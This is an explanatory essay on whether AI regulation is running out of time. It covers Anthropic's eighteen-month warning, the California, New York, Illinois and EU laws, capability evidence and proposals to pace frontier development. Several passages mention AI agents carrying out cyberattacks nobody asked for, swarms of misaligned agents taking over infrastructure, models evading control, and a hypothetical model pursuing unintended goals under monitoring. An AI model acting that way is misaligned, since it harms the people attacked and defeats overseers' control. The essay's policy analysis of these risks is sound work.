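# AI labs and safety advocates who say regulation is running out of time

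## The October 2024 warning and what happened by its deadline

Since 2023 the heads of several AI companies, some of their employees and some independent safety advocates have argued that governments have little time left to regulate AI well. The companies are frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The argument is a version of the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. On 31 October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told governments to act within eighteen months. The United States then had no federal statute on frontier models, and California's attempt to pass a state one had failed a month earlier.

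That attempt was Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm, and to remain able to switch off models they controlled, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required yearly outside audits and imposed duties that began before training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill selected models by cost and size, when smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous, and that it ignored where a system was used. He also wrote that any framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself". A month later, Anthropic cited the speed of AI, which Newsom had given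 as a reason for his veto, as a reason to pass a law.

### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* began with test scores. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, Claude 2 solved 1.96% in October 2023, the coding agent Devin solved 13.5% in March 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49% in October 2024. Anthropic presented these as one series without specifying which version of the test each score came from, so the trend may be less precise than it looks. On the hardest section of GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, the best score cited rose from 38.8% in November 2023 to 59.4% in June 2024 and 77.3% in September 2024, compared with 81.2% for human experts.

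Such scores measure knowledge and skill, and there was less evidence of danger. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which probes the company's models for dangerous abilities, had found that current models could already assist with a broad range of offensive hacking tasks. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had found that several models answered biology and chemistry questions about as well as PhD-level experts. But Anthropic conceded that the added help frontier models gave with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with existing software and the internet, was "still relatively small", though growing rapidly. The case for acting quickly therefore rested on the trend, and readers who doubted that high exam scores meant a model could help someone build weapons had little reason to accept the deadline.

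Anthropic also reminded readers that, about a year earlier, it had warned that frontier models might pose real risks in cybersecurity and those weapons domains within two to three years. The wording matches two documents from July 2023. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive told a Senate subcommittee that people might misuse AI on a large scale within that time in cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and especially biology. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published a day later, was narrower. It dealt with biology, and its estimate of two to three years applied to models without safeguards.

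Anthropic based its proposed remedy on its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), adopted in September 2023. An RSP consists of if-then commitments. The developer defines a capability threshold in advance, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and tests its models as they improve. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer must apply stricter safeguards. Anthropic sorted these safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels and activated the third, ASL-3, in May 2025. This tier includes classifiers that screen what users type and what the model answers, and block material useful for making chemical and biological weapons, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a later review of the policy. Anthropic left the higher tiers largely undefined, planning to define them once it better understood what such models could do.

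The scheme looked like a template for legislation because it burdens only models capable enough to warrant it and lets the developer revise the details as it learns. Anthropic called RSPs a prototype for regulation but said they could not replace it, because nobody outside a company could check whether it followed its policy or what its tests had found.

The first element Anthropic wanted from law was transparency. Companies would have to publish a policy like its Responsible Scaling Policy and a set of risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some mechanism to verify that these statements were accurate. The second was incentives for better practices, since a company could meet the transparency requirement by declaring very weak ones. Anthropic was openly undecided about how to create these incentives. Regulators might name the threats a policy has to address, under some standard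 of reasonableness, and leave the details to companies. They might instead specify the standard outright, or compare companies' policies and hold the worst to account. The third element was simplicity and focus, partly because Anthropic thought the cause of preventing catastrophes would suffer politically if people came to associate it with burdensome or illogical rules.

Anthropic preferred a federal law, which would be uniform and could draw on federal expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity. But it feared that Congress would be too slow, so it backed state laws as a backstop that a federal law could later override, or preempt. It also rejected regulating AI by use, the approach Newsom had leaned towards in his veto. The same consumer chatbot can write code, summarise documents or, in principle, assist with a weapon, so a regulator would have to anticipate every use. The underlying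 model is easier to track because building it takes hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Anthropic allowed that distinctions by use might make more sense for products that other businesses build on a model.

All of this was milder than what Amodei had requested fifteen months earlier. In his 2023 testimony, he suggested a law requiring new models to pass safety tests before release, and accepted that this might slow AI development substantially. In June 2026, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that measures such as transparency had "felt like all that was possible".

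### The record on 30 April 2026

The eighteen months ran out at the end of April 2026. The table sets the main laws against the three elements.

| Law | Position at the deadline | Transparency | Incentives for better practice | Simplicity and focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Mostly met; no independent check | Partly met; no minimum standard | Met |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted, but not in force until January 2027 | Mostly met, on paper | Partly met, on paper | Mostly met |
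| Illinois SB 315 | Still a bill; law from July 2026 | Met, with outside audits from 2028 | Partly met | Mostly met |
| EU AI Act | Duties in force since August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Partly met; much reporting goes to the regulator | Closest to met | Not met |
| US federal statute | None | Not met | Not met | Not met |

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year to the day after his veto. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the archive copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, their capability thresholds, the safeguards tied to those thresholds and their use of outside assessors. They must also publish summaries of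 their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model. These requirements are close to an RSP with legal force. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the labs' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for the Californian, New York and European rules.

The Californian version falls short on verification. It bars developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers, and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation. But legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists other provisions dropped since SB 1047: the shutdown requirement, the duties before training, and penalties tied to the cost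 of computing. The result is a transparency law that requires developers to disclose their safety practices but does not set the level of safety they must reach.

SB 53's approach to incentives resembles the lightest of the options Anthropic had suggested. The statute lists the threats: help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. Companies decide how to address them, and the law omits the reasonableness standard Anthropic had attached to this option. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

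Version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP, released in February 2026, dropped its commitment to pause development or deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready. The commitment was never unconditional, because a footnote had long let the company relax its safeguards if rivals did without them. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate document, so the change did not test SB 53, but it removed the prototype's firmest promise two months before the deadline. Williams and Freund judged the new version acceptable on balance, partly because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports, but noted that it still relied largely on self-reporting.

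The New York legislature's original RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to deploy models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments of 27 March 2026 replaced the original approach with California's template and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York still differs from California in requiring developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours rather than 15 days, and in letting the state's financial regulator write further rules. Developers don't have to comply until 1 January 2027, eight months after the deadline.

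Illinois missed the deadline. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology law, the state senate voted on the bill on 21 May 2026, it received final passage on 29 May, and the governor signed it on 6 July. Of the three state laws, this one goes furthest on verification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its mandatory independent audit the most notable departure from the shared template. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that preceded final passage, large developers must hire an auditor every year from 2028. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The audit covers compliance with the statute, including the developer's duty to follow its own framework. The auditor does not have to judge whether that framework is strong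 enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The European Union passed its AI Act before Anthropic issued its warning, so the Act can hardly be called a response. Under the timetable that lawmakers adopted in 2024, duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine developers until 2 August 2026. At Anthropic's deadline, the rules were therefore binding but not yet enforceable by fines. The Act presumes "systemic risk" in models trained with more than 10^25 operations. DLA Piper (2025) contrasts this threshold with California's, which is ten times higher. Developers of such models must assess and mitigate the risks and disclose what they do, which comes closest to Anthropic's second element. The Act does worst on simplicity, because these duties are one part of a very large law that mostly regulates AI by use, the approach Anthropic had advised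 against.

Congress passed no AI safety law, and the White House opposed state regulation. A week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). His later National Policy Framework called on Congress to preempt those laws. In its February 2026 review, Anthropic acknowledged that government action had "moved slowly" and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level.

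By its deadline, Anthropic had therefore got state legislation, its backstop, but not the federal law it preferred, and only one American frontier law was in force. It is hard to tell how much the warning contributed. Anthropic campaigned for SB 53, but the bill also grew out of the work of an expert group that California convened after the veto.

### Whether the forecast came true

Two to three years from July 2023 means July 2025 to July 2026, and the forecast held for cyber. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted what it describes as the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. In spring 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in widely used operating systems, web browsers and open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Policy* page. Undiscovered flaws have no patches, so a model that finds many of them is valuable to both attackers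 and defenders. Amodei treated Mythos Preview as proof "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance.

Anthropic's own planning for cyber risks seems to have lagged behind its forecast. In February 2026, months before Mythos Preview, the company revised its RSP and removed the references to cyber operations, which had never been a formal risk category but had been under active assessment. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic might have come to see such risks as unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

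The evidence is less clear for biology, the danger Amodei had stressed most in 2023. In small controlled studies with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, Anthropic found that novices with access to the model did somewhat better at weapons-related tasks than those without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. A year later Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests available. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because stronger models come out before such studies finish. In June 2026, with a month of the forecast left, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" those in cyber. This new forecast implies that the old one had not yet come true for biology. Anthropic dropped radiological and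 nuclear risks from the RSP in February 2026.

The forecast was clearly right in one domain out of several, but its wording makes it hard to prove wrong. Anthropic had written that models "might pose" real risks, and for biology it meant models without safeguards. It then added safeguards to its own models. The lack of an AI-assisted biological attack therefore cannot refute the forecast.

### Whether a window closed

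The forecast and the deadline need to be judged separately, because a risk can arrive on schedule while there is still time to legislate. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that the window for "proactive risk prevention" was closing fast, but it named no event or capability that would mark the window as closed, and it did not explain how it chose its eighteen-month deadline. The deadline falls three months before the latest date in the 2023 forecast and may have been based on it.

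On one reading, the window closes when the danger arrives, because rules made after that come too late to prevent it. Anthropic used "window" in roughly this way in its July 2023 post, which described the first faint signs of biological risk as opening a window to mitigate it before it became acute. By that measure, the window for cyber risk closed at about the time of the deadline, while the one for biological risk was still open. The October 2024 post also supports a second reading, that the window is the time available to write good laws, because Anthropic warned in it that delay might lead to "knee-jerk regulation" that hampers progress and prevents little. The state laws in force or enacted by April 2026, which legislators had spent months trimming, do not fit that description.

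On either reading, it was not too late to regulate after 30 April 2026. Illinois legislated two months after the deadline and produced the strongest audit requirement of the three states. Amodei, also writing after the deadline, said a "window of opportunity" had just opened because clear evidence of risk and public hostility to unregulated AI had made policymakers unusually willing to act. Under the 2024 warning, governments were supposed to act before that evidence came in.

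## Why advocates say lawmaking is too slow, and why others doubt it

Anthropic's deadline was one version of a broader argument for regulating early, which has four premises:

1. AI capabilities are growing fast, and the growth may speed up.
2. Legislation takes years.
3. Serious harm could come before the law does.
4. Rules written in haste after a disaster would be worse than rules written now.

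A reader can accept some of these and reject others. Slow legislatures, for instance, are a problem only if something bad is likely to happen before they act.

### Who makes the argument

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from "an amusing toy" to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he emphasized the speed of AI more than the slowness of law. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He concluded that labs had to slow the growth of capabilities, a proposal he calls pacing the frontier.

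The phrase came from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier labs, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI. *Pacing the Frontier* described a real risk that automated AI research would push capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them. It said that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. This request was narrower than Amodei's in September because it sought the option of a slowdown without calling for one. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added in a personal comment that labs should start designing these tools before the government got involved.

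In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly, and developers to help policymakers "dramatically accelerate development of robust AI governance systems". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, signed the letter. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) then wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that existing governance initiatives "lack the mechanisms and institutions to prevent misuse and recklessness". In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put it more bluntly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*: "We are running out of time" (Mowshowitz 2026).

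### How fast capabilities are growing

Much of the public evidence from inside a lab comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It begins with a measure developed by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024. A year later Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks. The last increase amounts to three doublings in twelve months, which fits Anthropic's figure of one doubling about every four months. The doubling time was previously seven months.

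The trend is more robust than the individual task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Anthropic also published internal data on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing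 about four times as much with Claude as without AI, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Anthropic had stronger evidence that Claude could carry out research than that it could direct research. Asked to speed up code that trains a small model, Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. To test judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unproductive path and asked models what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions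 only about 20% of the time.

That weakness matters because the parts of a process that do not get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. This rule from computing is called Amdahl's law, and Anthropic applies it to its own organisation. If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the total time falls to 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 of what it was, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Anthropic had already found that human code review was becoming such a bottleneck.

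An outside team from METR has since looked for the effect on the models themselves, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 interviewing employees and analysing internal data. The team relied partly on an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). With models from all developers included, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration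 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

The public data are also consistent with a one-time speedup at Anthropic rather than progress that feeds on itself. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the pace of progress in OpenAI's models doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. Nobody credited coding agents then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's models show one similar jump about a year later, so the company may have got the same one-time benefit late. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but finds none on one of its four metrics, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

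In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for a different measure, pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to each piece of text that came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that labs use this measure to set shared safety standards. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. From these, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If the logarithm is natural, the number of equally likely continuations the model is in effect choosing between now falls by about 14% a year,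 compared with 2% before.

The sevenfold figure is easy to overinterpret. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), it ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, and two indices of overall capability show no matching break. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated research all at once. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026) observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models became far more capable. The flat part of the curve therefore understates earlier progress,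 which makes the recent change look sharper.

Data on everyday work inside the labs is the most direct challenge to the forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation from benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation implied that by September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's internal estimate was about twelve minutes and Google's was about nine, so the extrapolation was 133 times the first and 177 times the second. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, since real work includes tasks that nobody could complete and Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, but the gap is too large to ignore. Progress is fast on tasks that a computer can mark, but it is much harder to establish on messy ones.

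### How long a law takes

The European Union's AI Act shows how slow lawmaking can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models, so lawmakers had to add them later. The Commission could not fine the developers of such models until August 2026, more than five years after its proposal. The US Congress has still not passed a frontier AI law.

States have been quicker. In Illinois, the governor signed a bill less than seven weeks after the senate voted on it in May 2026, partly because legislators could borrow from California. Yet the state's outside audits do not begin until 2028. Such delays are deliberate, because companies need time to comply and regulators need time to hire.

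Governments can also act without passing a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The claim that government is too slow therefore holds for Congress and for detailed legal duties, but not for every use of state power.

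### Whether harm could come first

In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was worried partly because of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a group of agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, though they did little economic damage.

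Tests by the UK AI Security Institute show how quickly AI models' hacking skills have grown. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded against it. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

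Models went from the easiest of these results to the hardest in about eight months. Most measures in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would start 18 months after enactment, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That is more than twice as long, and it doesn't include the time Congress would need to pass the bill. Had Congress enacted it in April 2026, when the first network fell, those measures would have begun in October 2027, ten months after the institute reported that the hardest network had fallen too. Had Congress enacted it on the day of that December report, they would begin in June 2028.

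However, this example compares the timing of a law with the timing of a capability, not of harm. The institute switched off the models' safeguards, used no active defenders and, because of a setup error, gave the models extra access at the start. Real companies have security staff, and OpenAI does not offer its models to the public without safeguards. The tests make it more plausible that a serious attack will come before the law, but they cannot show how likely that is.

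### The charge of alarmism

Critics doubt both the speed and the danger. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he saw no cause for concern (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In his view, Anthropic's figures on AI-written code showed a helpful technology rather than "a great leap". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all boarding the recursive self-improvement "hype train". President Trump went further in September 2026, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*.

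Forecasters outside the labs also expect slower progress. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). If those forecasts are right, Congress has decades to legislate before AI reaches that level.

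Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that even rapid technical progress need not outrun institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they separate advances in AI methods from the building of useful applications and from adoption by people and organisations. The later stages have their own speed limits. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it. Organisations adopt AI especially slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, and existing rules slow them further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades and want governments to build resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, rather than restrict models because of speculative dangers. On this view a false alarm does harm, because restrictions can remain in force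 after the fears that prompted them have faded.

Advocates can reasonably answer that the survey's milestone was very broad, while their argument depends on only a few dangerous abilities. An AI that cannot replace a good lawyer may still be able to break into a company network. Anthropic's cyber forecast came true more than twenty years before the median date for the survey's milestone.

The reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption only partly succeeds. Criminals can adopt a new system without the approval, training and insurance that a hospital needs. Slow adoption also offers little protection from automated AI research, which takes place inside a few labs that already use AI heavily. But defenders can use the same tools as attackers, and carrying out an attack takes more than finding a flaw. Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt sudden economic upheaval, but a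 much weaker reason to dismiss cyberattacks or loss of control inside a lab.

METR's assessment is better evidence against the accusation of hype than the lines of code that Giansiracusa dismissed in June. But because of its redactions, outsiders must take much of it on trust, and nostalgebraist's explanation gives Giansiracusa's doubt a firmer basis. Trump has softened his position, saying in early November that he did not mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

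### Whether haste makes worse law

The claim about hurried legislation has the least evidence. Its supporters could point to the Patriot Act, a broad surveillance law that President Bush signed 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Civil liberties groups have criticised the law ever since.

Disasters have also produced laws that people now admire. In 1937 a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans, and the following year Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and in 1958 Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration. Amodei uses that agency as his model for regulating AI. The drug law came about eight months after the deaths and the aviation law about two years after the collision, and in both cases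 evidence of a specific failure showed legislators what to fix. These examples are therefore an argument against panic more than against waiting.

Advocates can reply that those disasters were small enough to learn from. A society can investigate an air crash and improve the next aircraft, but it may not recover from an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes control. The case for acting beforehand therefore depends more on how bad the first serious accident could be than on the quality of the laws passed after it.

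### The timing dilemma

Regulating early is also difficult. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a new technology is easy to steer but its effects are hard to foresee, and by the time people know the effects, the technology is hard to change. Amodei cites this Collingridge dilemma to explain why Anthropic asked for transparency first. He wrote in June 2026 that in 2023 and 2024 there was "a high risk" that detailed legislation would impose pointless duties and miss the most important dangers. Anthropic had learned this from its own voluntary policies, which are much easier to revise than a statute. He warned that with a fixed list of safety requirements, the ones that mattered little could easily take up 95% of the effort while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list.

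In September he applied similar reasoning to the 2023 pause letter. He argued that a pause "made little sense" then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, he said, could teach researchers a great deal, and an extra year or two would be valuable.

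This partly weakens the earlier case for urgency. The mandatory safety tests that Amodei suggested to the Senate in 2023 are the kind of detailed rule he later thought likely to miss its target. He had also been warning of danger for years before he concluded, in an essay quoted in The Irish Times' *'Humanity needs to wake up' to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026), that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023". A legislator who held back in 2023 could fairly claim that Amodei now agreed with at least part of that decision. The 2024 request is easier to defend, since a government can make companies disclose what they find without knowing which risks will matter most.

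In objecting to a pause, he also overlooks part of what the signers of the 2023 letter wanted. Besides research on models, they asked for shared safety protocols and new systems of governance, neither of which had to wait for models worth studying. Three years later, the lab employees were asking the US government to help develop the missing tools for a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic says "we don't have that long", noting that comparable arrangements for arms control took decades to build.

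The dilemma is therefore a stronger objection to setting detailed safety standards early than to building institutions early. Officials could have spent those years learning to test models, gaining access to labs and working out how to verify a slowdown, even while the list of dangers kept changing. Amodei still wants governments to design rules for the dangers now emerging rather than try to anticipate later ones. But he worries that policymakers' first steps are already at least a year behind the technology. A rule written only for today's models will be further behind by the time it takes effect, unless someone has the power to revise it.

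## What binding but adaptable rules would require

Congress usually provides that power by setting lasting duties in a statute and leaving an agency to write the technical detail and update it as knowledge improves. US law bars anyone from flying an aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, for example, but leaves the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to decide how strong a wing must be. An AI statute could likewise forbid developers to release a frontier model that has not passed outside tests. A regulator, or private assessors it licenses, would choose the tests, the pass mark and which models must be tested. If a new danger appeared, the regulator could add a test without going back to Congress.

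Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was adaptable but not binding, because the company could rewrite it. A statute would be binding, but a fixed list of tests would keep it from adapting.

### From testing releases to limiting speed

In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing for every model trained with more than a set amount of computation. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three risks. If they revealed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The testers could work for an agency like the FAA or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models' weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly. Amodei thought AI might later resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more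 than aircraft and need stricter rules, but he did not want to write those rules yet.

Three months later Amodei was calling for a slowdown. A rule about releases does little to slow automated AI research, because a lab can use a model for that research long before releasing it. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but his proposal would now give the government a say over training and internal use as well as release.

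### One model under the November plan

Suppose an American lab is about to train a new model, Heron. The lab first has to know whether the law covers it. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei would regulate only companies at or near the frontier. A regulator would have to draw that line, most easily by the amount of computation, as in the June plan. Heron's developer is among the largest labs, so the law applies. A smaller firm might still build something dangerous below the line, and a Chinese lab would be outside the law. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and worse methods to steal. Their argument holds only while Chinese labs depend on American ones.

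When training begins, the lab must assess the risks, including whether Heron might pursue goals its developers did not intend, whether they could monitor it and whether someone could steal it. The lab is judging its own project, and because it can't test Heron yet, it has to extrapolate from older models and could miss a new ability. It repeats the assessment when its staff start using Heron internally and it can examine the model itself. It must also disclose serious incidents publicly.

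Next, a government agency or a licensed third party tests Heron. The testers decide which abilities to test and how thoroughly. They can fail by running out of time or by using a test that Heron passes for the wrong reasons. Some of the dangers on Amodei's list have no accepted test.

Tests of a model also reveal little about the company running it. If Heron's developers routinely ignored alarms from their monitoring system, an outside tester might never find out. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the lab with roughly the access of an employee, would be more likely to notice. Parekh compares them to bank supervisors. The evaluators would judge whether the lab's safety practices are adequate and check that staff follow them. But they may grow close to the people they supervise, or need the lab's permission to publish what they find. METR's recent study of Anthropic was published with much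 of its most informative evidence redacted. A statute could reduce that problem by requiring the lab to give the regulator an unredacted copy of the evaluators' findings.

The government then decides whether the lab may release Heron, and whether it may keep training it or using it internally. Officials would use the lab's assessment, the test results and the evaluators' findings to judge whether Heron presents an "unacceptable risk to the public". They could let a dangerous model through or stop a harmless one. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, still prefers government decisions to letting companies weigh the risks of their own products.

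Suppose the government approves Heron. If Heron is significantly more capable than earlier models, the lab then has to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of its successors. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. The initial wait would take up about a third to a half of a six-month development cycle.

The lab would lose less time than that, because it could keep working with its previous model and would forgo only the extra help Heron could have given. Lifland's group modelled a wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. In the model, the wait delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months, with wide uncertainty. Lifland called the wait promising but wanted a longer one.

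A fixed wait also becomes stricter as development speeds up. If labs produced a new model every three months, a 90-day wait would last almost the whole cycle, and Heron's successor would be nearly finished before Heron could help build it. The phrase "significantly greater capabilities" is the weak point, because a lab could split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none of them triggered the wait. Officials would also need to know which model the researchers were using each day, which is another reason to have evaluators on site.

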